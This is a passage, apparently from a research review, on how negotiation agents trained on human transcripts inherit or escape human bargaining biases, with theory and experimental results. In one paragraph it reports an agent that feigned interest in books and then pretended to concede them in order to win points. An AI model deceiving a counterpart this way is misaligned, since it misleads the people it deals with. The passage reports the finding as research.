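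Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate their result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a model departs from its demonstrator with probability *ε* in the situations that the demonstrator meets, and each step costs at most 1. Over *T* steps, the model's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most *T*²*ε*, and in the worst cases the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*.

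For example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each move, and that after its first mistake every later move is wrong too. In a ten-move negotiation, it makes 0.53 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later moves. In a twenty-move negotiation, it makes 1.97, nearly four times as many as in ten moves. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, still lists this compounding of errors as a limitation of every variant of behaviour cloning it covers.

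One remedy is to let the model act, record the situations it gets into, and have the demonstrator label the right move in each. Ross and colleagues showed that the model's shortfall against the demonstrator then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, provided that the demonstrator could recover from a wrong move. A negotiator can often recover by writing "sorry, I meant two balls", but not after accepting a bad deal. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) finds that in the worst case, consulting the demonstrator gives no improvement over plain copying.

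Newer theory is more favourable to plain copying. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that, with the logarithmic loss used above, longer tasks need not require more demonstrations if the total payoff stays within a fixed range and the set of candidate models is not too complex. Most of their analysis also assumes that one of these models behaves exactly like the demonstrator. The books, hats and balls task meets the payoff condition, since a party earns between 0 and 10 points however long the conversation lasts. It is harder to check whether a given network can represent everything that people do when they negotiate.

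All these results compare the model with its demonstrator, who, as Foster and colleagues emphasise, "is not assumed to be optimal". An agent's total shortfall therefore has two parts:

best deal − agent's deal = (best deal − people's deal) + (people's deal − agent's deal)

More transcripts of the same kind can shrink the second part, which includes compounding errors, but not the first. In the 70/30 example, even a perfect copy falls 2.8 points short of 14, and that entire shortfall is inherited from the human negotiators.

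### How an imitator can beat its teachers

The main theoretical objection to the inheritance argument is that people's mistakes may cancel out. Suppose that people again reach the 8–6 deal 30% of the time, but otherwise choose one of the other 23 divisions at random. Each wrong division then appears in only about 3% of transcripts. A faithful agent, which reproduces these frequencies, earns about 11.1 joint points, almost the same as before. But an agent that always chooses the most common division now earns 14 instead of 10, even though each of the people it learned from chose a wrong division more often than the right one.

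Zhang and colleagues say a model shows transcendence when it outperforms the best of its teachers. In their setting, this requires a low temperature, which turns the average of the teachers' choices into something like a majority vote. A low temperature is also sufficient if the choice that wins the vote scores better on average than the best teacher. They proved that this happens when a single teacher knows the right answer but sometimes chooses at random. It also happens when several teachers are each expert in a different area and guess at random elsewhere, as long as the test covers more than one of those areas.

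They tested the idea by training models to predict the next move in human games from the chess website Lichess. The models received only the written moves and the outcome of each game, without a board or the players' ratings. One model learned from games between players rated up to 1000, and another from games between players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both played at a rating of around 1500. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the explanation that weak players choose reasonable moves most of the time and blunder in different ways.

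A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform the players it learned from. The researchers suggest that its data were not diverse enough, and they found that the stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes them, because most players at 1500 lack the same skills.

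Negotiation may suit this method less well than chess. A chess player who blunders usually finds out within a few moves by losing a piece, but two people who settle for 5–5 may never learn that they could have had 8–6. The same mistake can therefore go uncorrected and become common.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small language model on statements by simulated experts about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The researchers designed the errors to be independent, but they say that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

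*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) documents shared errors among models rather than people. The models that got a benchmark question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly.

Repeating the vote does not help either. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses models that adapt to a single question and receive reward for matching their own most frequent answer. If a model initially gives the same wrong answer at least 75% of the time and draws 32 samples per round, that answer has at least a 98% chance of remaining the most frequent through ten rounds.

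### Learning from the right people at the right moment

Abreu and colleagues describe two ways a model can outperform the people it imitates even if their errors are not independent. One is skill selection, in which the model learns each subject from the people who know it, because experts write mostly about what they know. Even when each simulated expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts who kept to their own areas.

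A negotiating model could benefit in a similar way if good negotiators say things that poor ones don't. Suppose someone asks "Which items matter most to you?" in 25 of the 30 transcripts that end at 8–6, but in only 5 of the 70 that end at 5–5. Then 83% of the transcripts containing the question end at 8–6. An agent that always opened with the question and then sampled faithfully would average about 13.3 joint points, and one that instead took the most common course after the question would earn 14. This benefit depends on a reliable cue, however, and in the CaSiNo conversations between campers, asking about preferences was not clearly related to higher joint points.

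The other route, skill generalisation, combines pieces of knowledge that no single teacher put together. An agent might learn from some people to ask about priorities and from others to make package offers, and so find a trade that appears in no transcript, which filtering could not do. This was the hardest route in the experiments. On questions that required facts from two different experts, a larger model reached 34% accuracy, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers occurred most often. The model got above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

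A developer could also give better teachers more weight. *REALM* (2026) estimates each person's expertise from the data alone by treating each answer as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess. This suits errors that come from carelessness, but probably not errors that come from a shared bias. In the 70/30 example, the people who settled for 5–5 agree with one another most often, so such a method might well rate them as the experts.

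### Which human departures cancel

To predict which human departures from rationality an agent will inherit, we need to know whether different people would make the same mistake in the same situation.

| Departure | Shared or independent | Effect of always taking the commonest course |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting, misreading, typing slips | Mostly independent | Mostly removes it |
| Passing moods | Mostly independent | Mostly removes it |
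| Fixed-pie perception | Shared | Keeps or strengthens it |
| Taking issues one at a time | Shared | Keeps or strengthens it |
| Anchoring | Shared among people who face the same opening offer | Keeps it |
| Self-serving views of fairness | Shared among people in the same role | Keeps it |
| Short look-ahead | Shared | Keeps or strengthens it |
| Refusing low offers | Shared at the extremes, divided in between | Turns a gradual pattern into a fixed cut-off |

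A model that imitates human negotiators reproduces anchoring and self-serving judgement because it takes the opening offer and its own role as inputs. High and low opening offers bias people in opposite directions, as do the roles of plaintiff and defendant, but these biases don't cancel out in the model. When it plays a plaintiff, it continues as plaintiffs did, and the defendants' opposite bias doesn't correct it.

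Responders in the ultimatum game refuse about half of all offers of 20%. An agent that always gave the more likely reply would accept every offer above some threshold and refuse every offer below it, and a few extra refusals in the data could determine whether it accepted all 20% offers or none. It is also unclear whether removing the variation would be an improvement, since some of the people who refused did so on principle.

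Weak incentives can also lead many participants to make the same departure, since most will hurry if the pay rewards haste. The laboratory evidence is therefore only a rough guide to the departures in a given corpus. Still, the errors that lose the most joint points in the books, hats and balls task are mostly shared, and the objection from transcendence, that an agent can outperform the people it imitates, is weakest for shared errors.

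### Inferring what people wanted

A developer might try to avoid the problem by learning what people were trying to achieve and then pursuing those goals more competently. Inverse reinforcement learning infers those goals by looking for a reward function (a value for each outcome) that would explain the observed behaviour. Standard methods assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. People with systematic biases violate both assumptions.

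Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can infer about a person's preferences without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

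Suppose B refuses the swap that would lead from 5–5 to 8–6. At least three explanations fit:

- B wants points but distrusts any swap that A proposes.
- B decides perfectly well but dislikes seeing A get further ahead.
- B wants to *lose* points, and is bad at it in exactly the way that the first B is bad at gaining them.

An agent acting for B should accept the swap in the first case, refuse it in the second, and give everything away in the third. Watching B in more negotiations may not show which explanation is correct, because each can be extended to match whatever B does next.

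The third explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations does not rule it out. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Some equally useless explanations are among the simplest available, such as the claim that a person's only goal is to do exactly what they did. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would have to include details such as how strongly anchoring to an irrelevant number affects each kind of purchase, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

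Their argument that the realistic account is more complex is informal, and they present it as a conjecture. They also do not claim that it is impossible to know what another person wants. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree, because they share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, which the paper calls normative assumptions.

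The problem is also smaller for DealOrNoDeal and CaSiNo, where a developer can accept the assigned points as the goal instead of inferring one. But even a paid participant may have cared about fairness or finishing early.

### Modelling the biases

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the two main ways to make the assumed planner more realistic are to describe the biases by hand and to learn them from data.

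Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, took the first approach. Their model allows for false beliefs and for overvaluing immediate rewards. It divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures the person's impatience, and then calculates which combinations of goals, beliefs and impatience best explain the person's choices. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Under a standard model, these choices imply that the person prefers doughnuts. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because on one occasion the route to the café led past a tempting doughnut shop. In related experiments, people who saw similar routes also explained them by temptation.

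A negotiation model could treat a fixed-pie belief the same way. If B accepts 5–5 without asking any questions, the model would allow for the possibility that B wanted a better deal but didn't know one existed. The weakness of this approach is that researchers have to know which biases matter and how strong they are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals.

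Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried the second approach on simulated people who moved around a grid in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident and some impatient, and half of them also chose with random noise. One method first studied tasks with known rewards to learn how the person planned. The other had no known rewards and started from the assumption that the person was close to rational. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum reward an agent could earn by pursuing the goals it had inferred:

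| Assumption about the person | Share of maximum reward, averaged over all simulated people |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Rational with random noise | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a near-rational starting point | 86.4% |
| Planner learned without that starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases clearly beat assuming the wrong ones. But the last row supports Armstrong and Mindermann, because the method learned almost nothing useful without an assumption about rationality. The neural network that stood in for the person's planning was inexact. When the person was perfectly rational, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered only about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that a practical method would have to combine data with what psychologists know about human biases. Their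 simulated people were also far simpler than real negotiators.

Mistakes can even help an observer infer someone's preferences, if the observer knows what form the mistakes take. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever reward they prefer, so their route reveals nothing about their preferences. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more. Similarly, a job candidate who overestimates their chances and demands four remote days reveals a priority that a more realistic candidate might not mention.

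Preferences are also harder to infer from people who are still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied someone whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero with experience. An observer can work out that person's best action by copying their latest choice, but generally cannot recover how much they value the alternatives. This is a serious gap for logrolling, because A needs to know how many balls B would give up for a book, not just that B would most like to get everything.

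Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show that a passive record of someone's choices can fail to reveal a bias. For example, a person might try several opening lines but fail to notice a fifth of the successes. If a line works half the time, this person behaves exactly like an unbiased person for whom it works 40% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which person made them, however long the record.

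An observer can sometimes separate the two by intervening. To test whether a person discounts evidence against what they already believe, the observer can arrange a run of failures. A biased person will carry on where an unbiased one would switch to another approach. This test would not detect the person who overlooks a fifth of their successes, because they notice failures as often as anyone else. Raiffa's idea of offering people a better deal after they have signed is also an intervention.

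## What happened when agents were trained on human dialogues

If the theory of imitation is right, an agent trained on human negotiations will repeat the mistakes that people have in common but avoid some that vary from person to person. Between 2017 and 2023, four groups of researchers trained such agents and had them negotiate with people. All four used the task of dividing books, hats and balls, and one also used haggling over second-hand goods. Their models were tiny by today's standards, so the results are partly of historical interest, but they are still fairly direct evidence of what agents learn from transcripts.

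### Imitation, practice and planning

Lewis and colleagues began with an imitation agent, a small neural network that predicted the next word from one party's point values and the conversation so far. They built three more agents from it.

One agent practised by reinforcement learning in 4,086 simulated conversations with a copy of the imitation agent. The copy stayed fixed because, when both sides kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language. Another agent planned ahead instead of practising. Before each turn, it drafted ten possible messages, used the imitation network to simulate both sides of the remaining conversation five times for each, and sent the message that led to the most points on average. The last agent combined practice with planning.

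All four agents then negotiated with crowd workers, who believed that they were talking to other people:

| Negotiator | Points (agent–person) | Deals reached | Share of deals that were Pareto-optimal | Share of all dialogues with a Pareto-optimal deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7–5.8 | 76.5% | 66.2% | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3–5.0 | 67.3% | 69.1% | 47% |
| Planning | 5.2–5.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% | 56% |
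| Both | 4.6–4.2 | 57.2% | 82.4% | 47% |
| Two people (the training data) | – | 80.1% | 76.9% | 62% |

The imitation agent scored more than a point below its human partners, and weaknesses inherited from humans cannot alone explain the gap. Each conversation appears in the training data twice, once from each side, so the average lead in the data is zero. A perfect copy negotiating with similar people should therefore tie with them on average. The agent must have been softer or less skilled than the people it copied, or its partners must have been tougher than those in the data.

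The method used to choose the agent's words may have made it more likely to accept offers. As Lewis and colleagues point out, there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make another one, so accepting often gets a higher probability. Suppose people accept 40% of the time, always by writing "deal", and otherwise reply with one of six equally common counter-offers. Each counter-offer has a probability of 10%, so an agent that always sends the most likely message will accept every time. Lewis and colleagues sampled words at a temperature of 0.5, which would raise the acceptance rate in this example from 40% to 73% if applied to whole messages. An agent can therefore accept more often than the people in its data merely because their acceptances are worded more uniformly than their refusals.

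When the agent negotiated with a copy of itself, only 49.6% of the deals were Pareto-optimal, compared with 76.9% between people. Dividing two books, one hat and three balls at random would give a Pareto-optimal result 42% of the time, which is not much worse. If the agent had only reproduced people's inefficiency, its deals would have been about as efficient as theirs, so much of the loss must have come from imitating people poorly.

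Planning removed most of this extra waste. The planning agent used the same imitation network, but 78.3% of its deals with people were Pareto-optimal, a slightly higher share than in deals between people. So the network had learned enough from the transcripts to find good trades, but imitation alone did not use that information.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning performed better in simulation than with people. The agent that combined reinforcement learning with planning beat the imitation agent by 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached a deal in 94.4% of their negotiations, but in only 57.2% of its negotiations with people. It tended to keep rephrasing the same demand, and people often chose to leave with nothing, much as responders refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. Lewis and colleagues report that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperform imitators in negotiations with people,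 but for the agent without planning this is true only of completed deals. When failed negotiations count as zero, that agent scored 4.3 points and the imitation agent 4.7.

Some of the agents' habits don't look like imitation. In one conversation, an agent that valued only the hats first asked for the books too, then pretended to concede them and finished with 10 points to the person's 6. Lewis and colleagues say people in the data were generally honest, so the agent had learned to do this by pursuing points. Agents also annoyed people by writing "I agree" and then making a counter-offer. In the transcripts, messages beginning with "I agree" often come at the end of a conversation, and the researchers suspect the agents learned to use the phrase to get offers accepted.

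### Choosing the move before the words

He et al. tried to separate what an agent does from how it says it. In their system, hand-written rules reduce each incoming message to a coarse "dialogue act", such as proposing $150. A neural network trained on human negotiations chooses the next act, and a retrieval program finds a human sentence that fits it. The researchers compared this design with models that choose words directly, and had crowd workers negotiate with both.

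On the price scale below, 1 is again the negotiator's own target and 0 the midpoint. The scores appear to cover completed sales only.

| Negotiator | Price score | Sales closed | Points in books, hats and balls (agent–person) | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | −0.07 | 91% | 5.5–5.3 | 78% |
| Imitates words | −0.32 | 75% | 4.7–5.0 | 70% |
| Imitates acts | 0.06 | 84% | 5.2–5.0 | 67% |
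| Imitates acts, with added rules | 0.23 | 75% | 5.2–5.2 | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning on words | 1.00 | 31% | 2.9–1.8 | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning on acts | 1.00 | 22% | 3.3–2.3 | 38% |

For the television advertised at $275, with a buyer's target of $192, a buyer with the word imitator's average score would pay about $247, and one with the act imitator's score would pay about $231. Both agents learned by imitation from the same transcripts, so people's soft bargaining cannot account for the difference. He and colleagues say the word imitator agreed too quickly because phrases such as "deal" and "I can do that" were so common. In one conversation about a fitness tracker listed at $60, it offered $52, then accepted $60 when the seller repeated that price. The act imitator opened at $36 for the same item and paid $49. The two systems differ in other ways, including how they represent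 prices, so wording may not be the whole explanation.

The rules added to the act imitator were simple. When haggling, it proposed a price halfway between the two sides' latest offers and refused anything below its limit. When dividing items, it estimated the partner's values and gave up the items that seemed worth more to the partner than to itself, which is a basic form of logrolling. People rated this agent the most human-like machine on both tasks.

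Agents trained with reinforcement learning to maximize their own gain were stubborn and closed few deals. The word-based agent mostly repeated itself, and when it haggled, its three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of its output. Having the agent choose acts instead of words prevented the repetition, but the agent was still stubborn. The act-based agent was trained to maximize a score that counted a failed sale as −1, yet it averaged about −0.56 on that score with people (0.22 × 1 − 0.78 × 1), slightly worse than the word imitator's −0.49.

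The researchers also tried rewarding agents for equal outcomes. In the books, hats and balls task, a word-based agent trained this way earned 5.7 points for itself and 5.9 for its partner, while the agent that practised for its own gain earned 2.9 for itself. The benefit did not extend to haggling, where the same method produced a price score of −0.62.

### A deliberately narrowed corpus

The experiments so far compare agents with people, so they don't separate the faults of the data from the faults of the model. Kwon and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the data. They removed natural language and had agents exchange only five acts (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end). They then deliberately made the human data worse by sampling dialogues from the DealOrNoDeal corpus in which fewer than half of the acts were unique. This narrowed corpus contained many more instances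 of "agree".

An imitation agent trained on the narrowed corpus negotiated against an "expert", another imitation agent trained on the full corpus. The first agent was passive and let the expert take the larger share, though its deals were often Pareto-optimal. Since the two agents differed mainly in their training data, this is good evidence that agents pick up the agreeableness of the people they imitate.

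The experiment is much weaker evidence that agents learn to make wasteful deals from human data. According to Kwon and colleagues' statistics, deals in the narrowed corpus were Pareto-optimal about as often as deals in the full one. Narrowing the corpus made the human data more agreeable but not more wasteful, so the experiment could hardly have shown an agent learning wastefulness from them.

A high rate of Pareto-optimal deals also doesn't mean the agents created much value. The imitation agent reached the highest possible joint score in only 7% of negotiations, the best result of any method. Agreeableness can even waste value. In one conversation with a person, an agent trained by a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning accepted a proposal that gave the person everything, so it scored 0 points and the person scored 10. A ball in the pool was worth 6 points to the agent and nothing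 to the person, so the agent could have scored 6 by asking for it, and the person would still have scored 10.

Reinforcement learning alone had the opposite fault. The learner started from training on the narrowed corpus and then practised against a fixed imitation agent. It gained the largest lead over the expert but had the lowest rates of agreement and Pareto-optimality. Interleaving imitation training with this practice brought back the passivity.

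### Sending unfamiliar conversations to an expert

Kwon and colleagues blamed the practice partner for the reinforcement learner's aggression. A partner that has seen only the narrowed corpus doesn't know how to react when the learner tries something new, so it cannot discourage bad behaviour or reward good ideas. Their remedy, called targeted data acquisition, improves the partner during training. They call the learner Alice and the partner Bob:

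1. Alice and Bob both start as imitation agents trained on the narrowed corpus, and Alice practises against Bob for points.
2. Bob's model gives a probability to each of Alice's moves. The least likely move in a conversation determines how novel the conversation is.
3. The expert takes Bob's place in the most novel conversations and continues them with Alice to the end.
4. The researchers add these conversations to the data and retrain Bob, and Alice goes back to practising against him.

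If Alice keeps repeating an unfair demand, the expert can show Bob how to disagree or walk away, so the demand stops working. If she finds a trade that suits both sides, Bob can learn to accept it. In simulation, the resulting agent still scored much higher than its partners. It agreed more often and reached more Pareto-optimal deals than the ordinary reinforcement learner, but it reached fewer Pareto-optimal deals than the imitation agent.

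Two variations show that how human data reach an agent matters. When the researchers trained both Alice and Bob directly on the expert's conversations, Alice compromised more, her lead shrank, and the rate of Pareto-optimality rose. When they started both agents from random settings, with no transcripts, Alice still learned to negotiate. But the expert had learned from the full human corpus, so this did not test learning without human data.

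Kwon and colleagues tried the more obvious approach of giving the agent a bonus for Pareto-optimal deals. The agent reached more agreements, but a smaller share of them were Pareto-optimal. The researchers suspect that an all-or-nothing bonus gives too little guidance because it doesn't distinguish a nearly optimal deal from a terrible one.

Next, 101 people each negotiated with every agent in random order. The agents' ranking was similar to that in simulation. The agent trained with the expert's help got better outcomes for itself than the one trained with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, and it reached more Pareto-optimal deals than the one trained with reinforcement learning alone. But people got better outcomes than every agent they faced, including the expert.

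Kwon and colleagues conclude that people are more aggressive, on average, than even the full corpus suggests. This is plausible because the crowd workers had weak incentives. But in the full corpus, too, one negotiator's lead is the other's deficit, so leads average to zero. A perfect copy would therefore lose to live people, on average, only if those people differed from the ones in the data. The expert may have been an imperfect copy, like the imitation agent that Lewis and colleagues built. People may also bargain harder with a machine than with each other.

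Participants rated the agent trained with the expert's help and the mixed agent as the most effective, and said they would most like these two to represent them. Yet the plain reinforcement learner had scored more points for itself than the mixed agent.

### Exploiting the simulated partner

Human biases can affect a reinforcement learner through its simulated partner, which Kwon and colleagues call a second-order effect. If the partner imitates people badly, the replies that work best with it may work poorly with people.

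Suppose a simulated partner accepts a 9–3 deal 90% of the time but people accept it only 40% of the time, while both accept an 8–6 deal 95% of the time. In training, demanding 9 points earns 8.1 on average and demanding 8 earns 7.6, so the agent learns to demand 9. With people, demanding 9 earns 3.6 points on average, less than half the 7.6 it would earn by demanding 8.

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, argue that DealOrNoDeal makes this error likely. Because most of its dialogues end in agreement, a partner trained on them tends to agree however bad the terms. In one of their examples, the learner and its partner divide two books, one hat and three balls. The learner has A's values (1 point for a book and 2 for anything else), while the partner values the hat at 7, each ball at 1 and the books at nothing. The learner asks for the hat and the balls, and the partner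 accepts, which gives the learner 8 points and the partner 0. The learner could also have scored 8 by taking the books and balls, which would have left the partner the hat and 7 points. Because the partner accepted the first deal, the learner had no incentive in training to look for the second.

When two agents trained on human dialogues negotiate with each other, neither gives in, and they repeat their demands until time runs out. This happens more because the dialogues contain too few examples of people walking away than because of any weakness in the human negotiators.

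Chawla and colleagues tried two changes. The first was a "fair" reward, based on Fehr and Schmidt's full formula. This reward subtracts 0.75 points for every point of difference between the two sides, whichever side is ahead. A 9–3 deal is worth 4.5 to the agent and an 8–6 deal is worth 6.5, which gives the agent a reason to choose the more even deal. The second change kept the selfish reward but replaced the agreeable partner with an agent that had already learned to be selfish. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and gave both sides nothing, so a learner facing a stubborn partner had to make concessions to score any points.

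Combining two rewards with three training partners gave six agents. Each negotiated with about 100 people:

| Agent's reward | Partner in training | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint points | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation agent | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% |
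| Fair | Imitation agent | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% |

The selfish agent that practised against another selfish agent produced the most joint points. It failed to reach a deal about half as often as the agent trained in the standard way, and its completed deals were worth more joint points (13.39 against 12.82). Practice against a stubborn partner seems to have taught it to look for trades as well as to give in. In one conversation, it first asked for the only book, which was worth 10 points to the person and 2 to itself. It then proposed taking the ball and two hats instead, which gave it 7 points and the person all 10.

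This result supports selfishness less than the title suggests. The six agents' own scores did not differ significantly, and most of the improvement went to the people they negotiated with. The fair agents achieved nearly the same joint total with fewer failures, and people liked them more and were more satisfied with them. For a developer who cares only about the agent's own points, the experiment gives no clear reason to choose one kind of training over another, as long as the agent doesn't learn to drive people away.

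The researchers wanted to train one agent against a variety of partners so that it could adapt to whoever it met, but training became unstable when the partner kept changing. They suggest that the short DealOrNoDeal conversations may give an agent too little information to judge what kind of person it faces.

The same problem affects much larger models, which developers often train and test against a language model that plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people in customer-service conversations. The simulators were too cooperative and lacked realistic frustration, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of simulator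 affects training. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained against a role-playing model won only 51% of comparisons with the assistant it had started from, while one trained against a simulator that imitated people's real messages won 58%.

Neither study involved negotiation, but together they suggest that the main danger is an unrealistic partner, whatever its source. A partner trained to imitate people may be an improvement if its data fit the task. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, however, specialised simulators trained to behave like users resembled the customers less than the best general models did. A fixed partner can also distort training when no human transcripts are used. In Bergemann and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning against such a partner led agents to close more deals on worse terms.

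### What follows for the inheritance argument

Kwon and colleagues' passive agents are the best evidence that imitation reproduces behaviour whether or not it led to a good deal. There is some evidence that this holds for larger models too. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, fine-tuned language models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on messages from a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The models' mix of tactics became more like that of people, especially in building rapport, complimenting and apologising. But the training messages came only from players who were gaining territory, and the researchers did not test whether the models then played better or worse. The study therefore supports the claim that models pick up people's negotiating style, but it does not show whether they also pick up people's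 mistakes.

Other steps in building an agent can remove the shortfalls it learns from human dialogues. Planning made up for most of the imitation agent's waste, and a few hand-written rules made an imitator a better haggler than the average person in the same experiment. Reinforcement learning also removed the agreeableness, but it usually made agents stubborn, which people do not tolerate.

The conclusion that agents will fall short *in the same ways* as people has the least support. None of these experiments tested whether an agent treated the negotiation as a fixed pie, was swayed by the first offer or closed issues one at a time. They measured points, agreement and Pareto-optimality, and different mistakes can produce the same results. For example, an agent could reach a bad deal because it ignored the other side's priorities or because it lost track of how many balls there were.

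Small models make it harder to tell whether a poor result comes from the human dialogues or from the model's own mistakes. Lewis and colleagues trained their network from scratch on a few thousand short dialogues. When it negotiated with copies of itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the training data. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes of its own, which would make any inherited shortfall easier to see.

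In a game worth a few cents, it is hard to tell whether crowd workers were agreeable or just in a hurry, so passive agents may have learned their behavior from workers who wanted to finish early. Deal rates are also hard to compare across studies. Lewis and colleagues counted a negotiation as a failure when the two sides entered different final deals. Chawla and colleagues found such mismatches in nearly 30% of conversations and corrected most of them by hand, because the parties had usually agreed.

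A cleaner test would train the same model on two sets of transcripts from the same task, one by hurried novices and the other by well-paid people who had learned to look for trades. If agents miss trades mainly because the people they learned from missed them, the second agent should ask about priorities and propose swaps more often than the first. If both agents missed the same trades, the cause would more likely be the model or the method. Kwon and colleagues' experiment had the right structure, but it varied how repetitive the transcripts were instead of how well people negotiated.

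## Whether large language models bargain like the people they learned from

The small networks in those experiments learned from little besides a few thousand negotiations. A large language model learns from a vast amount of human text of almost every kind, including novels, court judgments, online arguments and advice on haggling. Its developers first train it to predict this text, which is a form of imitation learning and produces a base model. They then train it to be a helpful assistant, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. This produces a post-trained model, the kind that people normally use to negotiate for them.

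A large language model may bargain badly because it picked up the habit from human text, because assistant training made it too accommodating, or because it lacks the skill to keep track of offers and judge its opponent. A habit learned from human text should resemble the human one and already be present in the base model. A habit that comes from assistant training should be weaker or absent there, and a lack of skill should matter less in stronger models.

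### Anchoring in simulated price negotiations

Anchoring is the human bias that researchers have tested most directly in negotiating models. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models haggle over 161 items from the CraigslistBargain data. Copies of the same model played buyer and seller, each with its own target price and a randomly chosen personality. In one condition, the researchers gave the seller no instructions about how to open. In another, they told it to start above its target price, and in a third they also warned the buyer about this tactic. Each condition had 322 negotiations.

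The table converts their scores into positions between the two targets, where 0% is the buyer's target price and 100% is the seller's:

| Model playing both sides | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) | 69% | 97% | 83% |

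For the television advertised at $275, with a buyer's target of $192, GPT-4o's averages correspond to about $252 without the instruction and $274 with it. Warning the buyer lowered the price only to $270. Across the four models, the warning undid between a sixth and a half of the increase. People also remain influenced by anchors after a warning, so the models resemble them in this as well as in the direction of the effect.

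Telling a seller to open high may change more than the first number, however. The seller may also concede more slowly, and a buyer has some reason to take a high price seriously. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, ran a simpler comparison as part of AgoraBench, their set of simulated markets. They set the seller's initial price for a camera at either $550 or $520:

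| Buyer | Average price after $550 | Average price after $520 | Average price when the buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Each extra dollar in the opening price added between 18 and 49 cents to the final price. Oh and colleagues also found an advantage in making the first offer, but only for the two Pro models. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid slightly more when it made the first offer.

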